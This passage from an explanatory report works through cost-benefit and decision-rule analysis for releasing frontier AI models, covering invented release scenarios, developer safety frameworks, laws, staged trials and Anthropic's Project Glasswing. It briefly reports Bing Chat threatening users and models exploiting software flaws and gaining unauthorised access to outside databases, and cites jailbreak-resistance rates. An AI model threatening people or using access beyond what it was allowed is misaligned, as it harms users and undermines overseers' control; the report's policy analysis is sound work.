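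An analyst who leaves out benefits because they are hard to measure will block some releases that would have done more good than harm. Using the value of AI as a whole, instead of the benefit the release would add, leads to approving almost anything. For example, a release that would add $5 billion of expected harm and $1 billion of benefit should fail a cost-benefit test, but it would pass if the analyst compared the harm with the $172 billion that AI tools are worth to American users.

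Making different assumptions about attackers and honest users can also bias the result. If an analyst assumes attackers have a year to learn but estimates benefits from the average user's first weeks, the comparison favours restriction. Honest users learn too, so an expected value should allow for learning by both groups.

A developer could measure marginal benefit directly by randomly assigning workers either the new model or the best existing one. The difference may be small, however, and detecting a small difference takes a large trial. If task times typically vary by about 50% from person to person, a trial would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% saving in time. At Merali's maximum payment of $30 a task, that would cost about $590,000, less than a third of the cost of the Active Site laboratory trial. A much smaller trial could detect a 20%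 saving.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The benefits go disproportionately to people who already use AI a lot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median regular user valued a month of access about $37 more than the median infrequent user did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, people get better results the longer they have used Claude, which could widen existing inequalities. Anthropic found that use per person closely follows national income, and saw no sign in late 2025 that low-use countries were catching up.

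The people at risk from a release are often not the people who benefit. A small company can lose its data to criminals using a model its employees have never tried, and a pandemic would spread to countries where hardly anyone uses AI. Suppose a release is worth $10 each to 100 million users and causes 1,000 small companies to lose $800,000 each. The gains come to $1 billion and the losses to $800 million, so the net benefit is $200 million.

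Economists call such a result a potential improvement under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though the criterion does not require them to do so. Unless a court, an insurer or the developer compensates the companies, each is still $800,000 poorer. An analyst can show this by reporting gains and losses separately for each group. Some analysts also give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poor person than by a rich one, which can change the sign of the total.

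## Combining harms and benefits into a decision

Once an analyst has estimated the marginal harm and benefit of each release option, ranking the options takes a few lines of arithmetic. The example below does this for an invented model, using made-up numbers.

### An invented assessment

A developer has a model that rivals will match in 120 days, so the developer counts no benefit or harm from its own release after that. General access to the model is worth $100 million a day more than access to the next best model. Ordinary misuse, such as fraud and ransomware, would cost an extra $1 billion over the whole period. The release would also add a probability *p* of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, which is equivalent to 500,000 deaths if the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

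In billions of dollars, the net benefit of general release is

$$120 \times 0.1 - 1 - 5000p = 11 - 5000p$$

The alternative is to give the model only to vetted users for 60 days and then release it to everyone. The vetted users capture 30% of the daily value. This staged option halves ordinary misuse and cuts *p* to a quarter, so its net benefit is

$$60 \times 0.03 + 60 \times 0.1 - 0.5 - 1250p = 7.3 - 1250p$$

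Withholding the model has a net benefit of zero.

| Added probability of catastrophe (*p*) | General release | Staged release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10.5 billion | $7.2 billion | General |
| 0.05% | $8.5 billion | $6.7 billion | General |
| 0.2% | $1.0 billion | $4.8 billion | Staged |
| 0.4% | −$9.0 billion | $2.3 billion | Staged |
| 1% | −$39.0 billion | −$5.2 billion | Withhold |

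General and staged release are equally good when *p* is 3.7/3750, or about 0.1%. General release is best below that. Staged release is best from there up to 7.3/1250, or about 0.58%, and above that the developer should withhold the model. General release is still better than withholding the model up to 0.22%, so an analyst who compared only those two options would recommend general release at 0.2% and give up the $3.8 billion that staging would add.

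The most doubtful assumption is that staging cuts *p* to a quarter. The model still spends 60 of the 120 days in general use, so if the risk were proportional to days of general access, staging would only halve *p*. Staging could cut *p* to a quarter only if the vetted users spent the first 60 days repairing weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit in the second 60. If staging only halves *p*, it is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.15% and 0.29%.

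### Disagreement about the probability

Raising *p* by a factor of about six, from just below 0.1% to just above 0.58%, is enough to span all three recommendations. Expert estimates can differ by much more. The human and simulated experts' estimates of added ransomware risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the two ends of Gryphon Scientific's range for laboratory accidents differ by a factor of 23. Two competent analysts with the same test results could therefore disagree completely, one recommending general release and the other no release.

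The decision can depend on how the analyst averages the estimates. Suppose three experts put *p* at 0.01%, 0.05% and 1%. The median (0.05%) and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product, 0.08%) favour general release, but the ordinary mean (0.35%) favours staging. If the analyst gives each expert an equal chance of being right, the ordinary mean is the correct one, because net benefit changes in proportion to *p*. But the third expert's estimate then largely determines the outcome. Without it, the mean would be 0.03%, which favours general release.

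Starting from the break-even points can make the disagreement easier to handle. The value of *p* is hard to estimate, but it is somewhat easier to discuss whether it exceeds 1 in 1,000 and which threat pathway would have to work for it to be that high.

### What the calculation leaves out

A single figure of $5 trillion hides the possibility of something much worse. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least $1 trillion, and the chance that it costs more than *x* trillion is $x^{-\alpha}$. For any α above 1, the average cost in trillions is

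$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

With α = 1.25 the average is $5 trillion, as in the example. With α = 1.1 it is $11 trillion, and the break-even points fall to about 0.045% and 0.27%. No evidence from past disasters could distinguish these two distributions, because they differ so little in what anyone could observe. The chance that a catastrophe costs more than $100 trillion is 0.3% with α = 1.25 and 0.6% with α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

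The economist Martin Weitzman described a general version of this problem, known as the dismal theorem, in a 2009 paper on climate change. Nobody has data on the worst outcomes, so analysts have to infer their probability from limited evidence. This uncertainty gives the distribution of losses a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as losses grow. If the harm from each further loss also increases without limit as people become poorer, the expected value of protecting a little future consumption is infinite. By this calculation, it is worth giving up almost anything today to reduce the risk.

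William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the infinite result depends on special assumptions, especially about how bad near-total ruin would be. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by capping the largest possible loss, but the average loss then depends on the cap. With α = 1, a cap of $1,000 trillion gives an average of $7.9 trillion, and a cap of $10,000 trillion gives $10.2 trillion. The cap affects the average much more when the tail is fatter.

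The analysis itself may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg addressed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety arguments for a large particle collider. They divide the probability of a disaster into two parts:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})$$

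Suppose a careful assessment puts *p* at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case *p* is 2%. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times the assessment's figure and just enough to change the recommendation from general to staged release. Over 90% of the combined estimate comes from the chance of a flaw, so more precise work within the same assessment would hardly help. A second team using a different method might help, because it could find the flaw.

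Such flaws occur even in expert work with high stakes. In 1954 the bomb in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. An error can also make a risk look too high, but the true risk can be much further above an estimate of 0.01% than below it.

Expected value also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $5 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $5 billion. This makes sense for an insurer with thousands of separate policies, whose good and bad outcomes average out, but less sense for a loss too large for later gains to make up. Most of what society loses by withholding the model for 120 days is easier to recover, because the same software or research arrives four months later. Some of the loss is permanent, though, because patients who die during those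 months gain nothing from a later release. The net-benefit formula can give irreversible losses more weight, but somebody has to choose how much.

The sum also doesn't show who bears the risk. With 500,000 deaths spread evenly over 8 billion people, a *p* of 0.1% gives each person a 1 in 16 million chance of dying. Most of them have not agreed to it. A natural response is to limit the risk that anyone may impose on another person, whatever the benefit to others. British nuclear regulation has such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

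The invented model easily meets that standard. Its *p* would have to reach 1.6% before anyone's personal risk rose to 1 in a million, and the expected-value calculation would rule out release at a much lower *p*. Limits on individual risk protect people who live beside a power station, but they hardly restrict a small chance of killing a great many people all over the world. A limit on the probability of the disaster itself would restrict that risk more. Some researchers want panels that include members of the public to help set this limit.

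### Other decision rules

Instead of choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit, a developer can apply a fixed limit on risk. The American aviation regulator, for example, requires every manufacturer to ensure that failures which would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For the invented model, suppose the limit on the added probability of catastrophe is 0.05% per release. The developer may then choose general release if *p* is at most 0.05%. It may choose staged release if *p* is at most 0.2%, because staged release cuts the probability to a quarter of *p*. If *p* is higher, the developer must withhold the model.

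A fixed limit is simple to state and leaves less room for argument once the developer has invested in a launch. But it requires an estimate of *p*, and it does not show whether a permitted release is worthwhile. If the model's benefits were a tenth as large, at $0.01 billion a day, with the same risks and *p* at 0.03%, the limit would allow general release even though the release would have an expected loss of $1.3 billion.

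Combining the two methods avoids that mistake. Decision-makers first use the limit to rule out options that are too dangerous, then use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the rest. British safety regulators use a related system called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, some are low enough to accept, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. The operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

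ALARP therefore favours caution more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. With *p* at 0.05%, staging the hypothetical release costs $3.7 billion, net of the ordinary misuse it prevents, and removes $1.9 billion of expected catastrophic harm. Staging would fail an ordinary analysis, but ALARP would still require it if the threshold for grossly disproportionate costs were three times the benefit.

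Worst-case rules ignore probabilities. The best known, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the catastrophe happens, general release ends at −$4,989 billion and staged release at about −$4,993 billion, while withholding stays at zero. Withholding is therefore the maximin choice for any *p* above zero, even one in a trillion. Maximin also ranks staged release below general release, because the catastrophe costs the same in both cases and staging earns less beforehand. Any reduction in the probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the ranking. The case for withholding also assumes that withholding has no disastrous outcome of its own. If the model might have helped to stop a pandemic, every option has a terrible worst case and maximin offers little guidance.

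Another approach is to look for an option that does tolerably well under many assumptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option in many plausible futures and judge it on several measures of success. A small version of this test for the invented model pairs each of three values of *p* (0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%) with each of three costs for the catastrophe ($1 trillion, $5 trillion and $30 trillion). Staged release comes within $5 billion of the best option in eight of the nine cases, general release in six and withholding in three.

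Staging does badly in the ninth case, despite looking safe by that count. A 0.5% chance of a $30 trillion loss gives it a net benefit of −$30.2 billion there. Withholding is never more than $10.9 billion behind the best option, so it is the choice under minimax regret, a rule that minimises the largest possible shortfall. Without the ninth case, the choice under that rule would be staging. Robust methods don't need a single value of *p*, but they give a lot of influence to whoever decides which futures are plausible.

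The table applies all five rules to the invented model. Its last column uses the version with a tenth of the benefits.

| Rule | *p* = 0.03% | *p* = 0.15% | *p* = 0.4% | *p* = 0.03%, small benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected net benefit | General | Staged | Staged | Withhold |
| Fixed limit of 0.05% | General | Staged | Withhold | General |
| Limit, then cost-benefit analysis | General | Staged | Withhold | Withhold |
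| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Close to the best in most of the nine cases | Staged | Staged | Staged | Withhold |

The table shows the fixed limit on the assumption that the developer chooses the widest release it allows. A limit followed by cost-benefit analysis has the fewest obvious faults of the five rules. It rejects releases with too little benefit, as an expected-value rule does, and also guards against an analyst who is too optimistic about a very large benefit. It still needs a defensible limit, and there is no agreed limit for AI.

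### What developers' frameworks say about benefits

Meta (2025) came closest to this combined rule in its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company listed catastrophic outcomes and asked how much a model would help someone bring them about. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model. It was "high" if it gave significant help, and "moderate" if it did not. Meta promised to weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below the critical level.

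The framework's table of measures left less room for weighing benefits than that promise suggests. Meta would stop developing a model if its risk was critical, and would not release a high-risk model unless it could reduce the risk to moderate. Benefits could therefore affect an external release only once the risk was moderate. If the invented model had given attackers significant help that Meta could not remove, Meta would have kept it inside the company whether it was worth $0.1 billion or $10 billion a day.

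Meta also gave no method for measuring benefits. It called measuring them "an imperfect science" because benefits and risks appear at different times, the value of research is hard to measure, and it is unclear how much even a known productivity gain matters to society. The same difficulties apply to harms, which Meta still sorted into three levels.

In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the discussion of benefits almost unchanged but drops the promise to weigh them when risk is below the critical level. The new version allows release at every risk level if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations". The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is easier to meet than uniquely enabling one. Meta also says that final decisions may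 consider factors outside the framework, so benefits may still influence them in ways outsiders cannot see.

In one example from the new framework, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to get around its safeguards. These figures help estimate *s*, the share of attackers whom safeguards stop, but they don't give the remaining probability of a catastrophe. Meta also doesn't explain why 40% is enough and 30% would not be.

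Anthropic has moved towards the language of costs and benefits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first safety policy set out capability levels with required safeguards and committed it to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an aim to ensure, from the point of view of the whole world, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A cost-benefit analysis uses the same criterion, but stating it as a general aim is much less than publishing an estimate for each release.

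*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and none stated that risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. Neither company attaches a probability to these figures, so the invented model would count as a potential source of severe harm whether *p* was 0.001% or 10%.

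### Definitions of catastrophe in law

Laws use similar definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". "Foreseeable" and "material" presumably exclude very remote possibilities, but it is unclear whether they exclude a 0.1% risk.

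These definitions determine which risks a company must assess and report, but not when it should release a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own. Such a law classes losses of $2 billion and $5 trillion alike as catastrophic, though the second is 2,500 times as large. It may also leave out the hypothetical model's ordinary misuse, because a billion dollars lost in thousands of separate frauds is not a single incident.

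The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the arithmetic in this section. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the code allows companies to express a risk as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, though it also accepts verbal scores such as "moderate". Companies must decide in advance what risk is acceptable and add a safety margin, which should cover improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, and the possibility that users will get around the safeguards. According to the paper, developers' thresholds often lack such margins. For the invented model, a developer that believed the true value of *p* could be three times its estimate would switch to staged release at an estimate of 0.033%.

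### Whether cost-benefit analysis suits the problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects to relying on cost-benefit analysis for these decisions, calling it "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". Drawing on an international standard for choosing risk assessment techniques, the paper argues that the method has trouble with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify, both of which are central to frontier AI. Discrimination and the loss of public trust are hard to express in dollars, and leaving them out amounts to valuing them at zero. The paper also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty by making estimates look more precise than they are.

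The invented assessment gives this objection some support. A memo that reported a net benefit of $8.5 billion for general release would look precise, although its *p* of 0.05% might be ten times too high or too low. If *p* were a tenth as large, the net benefit would be $10.75 billion, and if it were ten times as large, there would be a net loss of $14 billion. The paper also acknowledges that the alternatives, including robust decision making and methods that score options on several criteria, are largely untested for frontier AI.

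A threshold doesn't remove the comparison between harm and benefit, however. If a developer refuses to release the invented model generally because *p* is just above a limit of 0.05%, and its only alternative is to withhold it, the developer gives up $11 billion to avoid a 0.05% chance of catastrophe. That decision makes sense in terms of expected value only if the catastrophe would cost at least

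$$\frac{\$11 \text{ billion}}{0.0005} = \$22 \text{ trillion}$$

The developer may well believe that, but readers can't tell from a published threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that never states its risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then have difficulty examining that tolerance.

Even the definitions of catastrophe imply a price per person killed or injured. California's definition treats 50 deaths or injuries as equivalent to $1 billion, which implies $20 million per person. xAI's figures imply $10 million. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the implied figure is $100 million. These round numbers were probably chosen to mark out very bad events, not to price lives. But anyone who used the definitions to decide which models to release would be applying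 those prices.

This reply shows that thresholds involve trade-offs, but not that every developer should replace its thresholds with an expected-value calculation. A limit fixed in advance can protect a decision from an analyst who has reasons to exaggerate the benefits, and a society may reasonably refuse certain risks without putting a price on them. The calculation is most useful for checking a threshold. If a limit implies that a catastrophe would cost only $50 billion, or more than the value of everything people own, whoever set it should explain why.

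### Who has to provide the evidence

When the evidence on *p* is thin, the decision depends heavily on the default. Brooks, whose case for open frontier models appeared in the previous section, wants the default to be release. He argues that a risk estimate has three parts: the probability of harm, its consequences and the confidence in both figures. He would allow restrictions only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence and no less burdensome measure would deal with the risk. He would then weigh "proven risks against countervailing benefits". To show how little is proven, he cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found wide disagreement among experts about loss of control and described AI's real-world effect on biological attacks as unclear.

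Others have made related arguments about regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

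In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, which excludes many effects on society. And a record without disasters can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

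Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Their stronger point is that a company which must release its model unless somebody proves it dangerous has little incentive to look for proof, and may have legal reasons not to write down what it finds.

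Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, such as releasing it. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, let outsiders examine those assessments and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, which they think would need careful cost-benefit analysis. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence.

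The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release, disclosure of the results to government bodies, and a written explanation of the decision. Casper and colleagues also want outside evaluation. Some of the evidence Brooks thought was missing in August 2025 has since appeared. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the implementation of SB 53, says that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence for later policy, and says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

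The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the losses while the evidence is incomplete. Brooks is right that confidence matters, but an expected value already includes it. Suppose an analyst sees a 10% chance that a threat pathway works at all, and thinks *p* is 4% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The expected *p* is 0.4%, and staged release is best. Multiplying by 10% again because the evidence is weak would count the same doubt twice, reducing *p* to 0.04% and making general release look best. Treating every unproven risk as zero would make general release look best whatever the value of *p*, and the analyst could not correct the mistake until after an attack.

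A fixed standard of proof also ignores how much a restriction costs. Suppose the invented model is either harmless, with a *p* of zero, or dangerous, with a *p* of 2%. Staging costs $3.7 billion if the model is harmless and saves $71.3 billion if it is dangerous. Staging is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%, but withholding the model altogether becomes the best option only above 29%. A 10% suspicion would therefore justify 60 days of restricted access but not a refusal to release. A rule that required near-certainty before any restriction would allow general release at either threshold.

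## Releasing in stages to learn before deciding

In the invented assessment, staging lowered the risk of catastrophe but could not inform the developer's decision, because general release followed after 60 days whatever happened. A developer can do better by waiting for the results of the first stage before choosing the second. If it has kept the weights to itself, it can respond to evidence from restricted use by releasing the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it. Publishing the weights on the first day gives up that choice. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

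### When a trial is worth running

Suppose a model is either safe, in which case immediate general release would bring a net benefit of $10 billion before rivals catch up, or dangerous, in which case it would bring a net loss of $60 billion. The developer could first run a trial with 5% of the eventual users, lasting a fifth of the time until rivals catch up. The trial itself would bring 1% of the gain or loss, and a general release afterwards would bring 80% of it. Withholding the model is worth zero. The other options have these expected values:

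| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Trial that always detects the danger | Trial that detects it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $7.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 20% | −$4.0 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

At 2%, the harm from delay outweighs the value of the information. At 10%, a trial is better than immediate release. At 20%, a developer that could not run a trial should refuse to release the model, but one that can run a trial can expect a net gain from it, provided the trial detects the danger at least a third of the time. If the trial is less reliable than that, the model is still too risky to release after a clean result, so the trial cannot change the decision.

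The trial also has to be reversible, which rules out releasing open weights. Even a closed trial stops being reversible if somebody steals the model. The trial users must resemble later users closely enough for the results to be informative. For example, a trial with hospital researchers may show how often a model misleads experts, but not what a fraudster would do with it. Finally, the harm has to appear among a small number of people within weeks. A trial will quickly reveal a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, but not a gradual loss of users' own skills over two years.

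### A two-stage rule for regulators

A developer that considers only its own profit may run too large a trial, or none. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out what a regulator should do about this. Their model has two periods, one developer and a population of identical households. People who use the AI system gain from it, but each additional user imposes a small harm on everyone else. Nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and neither treats the other's disagreement as a reason to change its mind. The regulator cannot observe what the developer believes.

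In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or to a limited group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is, though each additional user adds less to that chance than the one before. Both sides see the result before the second period, when the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

In a hypothetical example, a system has 1 million potential users, who each value it at $100 per period and pay that price. Each user causes either $10 or $210 of harm to others. The regulator sees a 30% chance that the harm is $10, so it expects $150 of harm and a net loss of $50 per user. The developer puts that chance at 75%, so it expects $60 of harm and a net gain of $40 per user.

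Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes to others. The regulator could tax harm after it occurs, which works much like legal liability. The developer would then expect to earn $40 per user after paying $60 in tax, so it would skip the trial and release the system to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, society would lose $50 million in the first period. If the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs about the risk, the same tax would produce the right decision, unless the damage exceeded what the developer could pay.

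Alternatively, the regulator could tax expected harm by charging its own estimate of $150 per user in advance. The developer would now lose $50 on each first-period user, so it would want only a trial. But it would still be too confident that the trial will go well. If the harm turns out to be low, each second-period user brings a net benefit of $90. The regulator gives this a 30% chance, so it values the information at $27 per potential user, or $27 million in total. With its 75%, the developer values the same information at $67.5 million. Suppose the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population in the trial. For a trial with *m* users, the regulator's expected net benefit is

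$$27{,}000{,}000\sqrt{\frac{m}{1{,}000{,}000}} - 50m$$

This is highest at 72,900 users, where it is $3.6 million. The developer would choose 455,625 users, which the regulator expects to produce a loss of $4.6 million. Raising the tax to $225 per trial user would lead this developer to choose 72,900 instead, but the regulator could calculate that rate only if it knew the developer's 75% estimate. Developers who had to report their beliefs would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less tax. A single tax rate for all developers would make some trials too large and others too small.

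Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule solves this problem. The regulator first compares expected benefit and harm using its own estimates. If the benefit is larger, it allows full release. Otherwise it permits a trial with a cap on the number of users, set at 72,900 in the example. After the trial, it repeats the comparison with the new evidence and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the cap allows, so they all go up to the cap, and the regulator never needs to know what they believe.

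The result defines the "social optimum" as the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 75% is correct, immediate release would have been better, so the rule protects society from overly optimistic developers but not from overly cautious regulators. The result also assumes that the release can be reversed. If it can't, as with open weights, the rule reduces to a single decision about whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Finally, the result assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial can do only a little damage, and that what the trial reveals depends on how many people take part, not on who they are.

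The model also has only one developer. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, examines competing firms and finds that starting with a narrow release is most valuable when the size of the harm is very uncertain. But the restricted stage gets shorter as the advantage of being first to market grows, because a firm that limits access gives up more customers. A regulator could enforce the same cap on every firm in its own country, but those firms would still face pressure from foreign rivals.

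### Early access for defenders

A restricted release can be useful even if the developer learns nothing from it, because it gives other people time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* studies this as a game in which a developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new model. The defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has fewer steps. If both get the new model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still tends to finish first. With early access, the defender works with the new model while the attacker still has the previous one.

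To solve the game, the researchers needed to know the chance that each step succeeds within a week. Nobody has measured these chances directly, so they had GPT-5.1 take the roles of five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and developers' reports. This simulated panel rated GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It put the weekly chance of writing a patch at 24% with Opus 4.6 and 31% with Mythos Preview. The chance of turning a known flaw into a working attack rose more steeply, from 14% to 26%.

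When both sides always have the newest model, the move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the game's measure of attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off. Withholding the new model from both sides gives the defender no head start either. The researchers then varied the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each new model, and found that early access was usually the best choice:

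| New model | Previous model | Runs in which early access was best | Median length of early access | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These figures are for a single software flaw. With two flaws at once, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 rounds of the game to 24. Each round represents a week, so 24 rounds is about 168 days.

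The length of the window also depends on how much delay costs the developer, for which there are no public data. The researchers assumed that each week of delay costs 5% of the damage that one unpatched flaw under attack causes in a week. A 24-week window then costs the equivalent of 1.2 weeks of such damage and saves the defender about 3.5 weeks' worth. A higher cost of delay shortens the window, although some early access remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they tried.

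Other assumptions affect the estimate. The game treats all defenders as one player who can see how far the attacker has got, which makes defence look easier than it is. It assumes the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, while real criminals also care about costs and would attack less. It also assumes no rival releases an equally capable model during the window. The results depend most on how quickly the defender can write and test patches, which turned out to be the main difficulty in practice.

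### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic opened early access to Claude Mythos Preview for 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as an example of the kind of trial their theory predicts, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to give defenders a head start, which is closer to *The Oracle's Gambit*.

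Anthropic widened access in steps. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. They included NATO and the European cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. The public got Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, but the US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the findings without using the model directly.

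In October, after 26 weeks, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a permanent programme for vetted security professionals, with three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on 50 hacking tasks at different levels. Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with defensive access. At the next level, which is for authorised simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Stages can therefore differ in what a model will do as well as in who may use it.

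The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on May 22, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The Hacker News reports that by October, a survey of some partners had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July.

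Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed Anthropic's public ledger, where Anthropic by then claimed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

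*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. That is too harsh, because the count covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software, not partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes. The complaint about the burden on volunteers is better supported. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

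VulnCheck, a security company, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Its researcher takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that attackers had easier targets.

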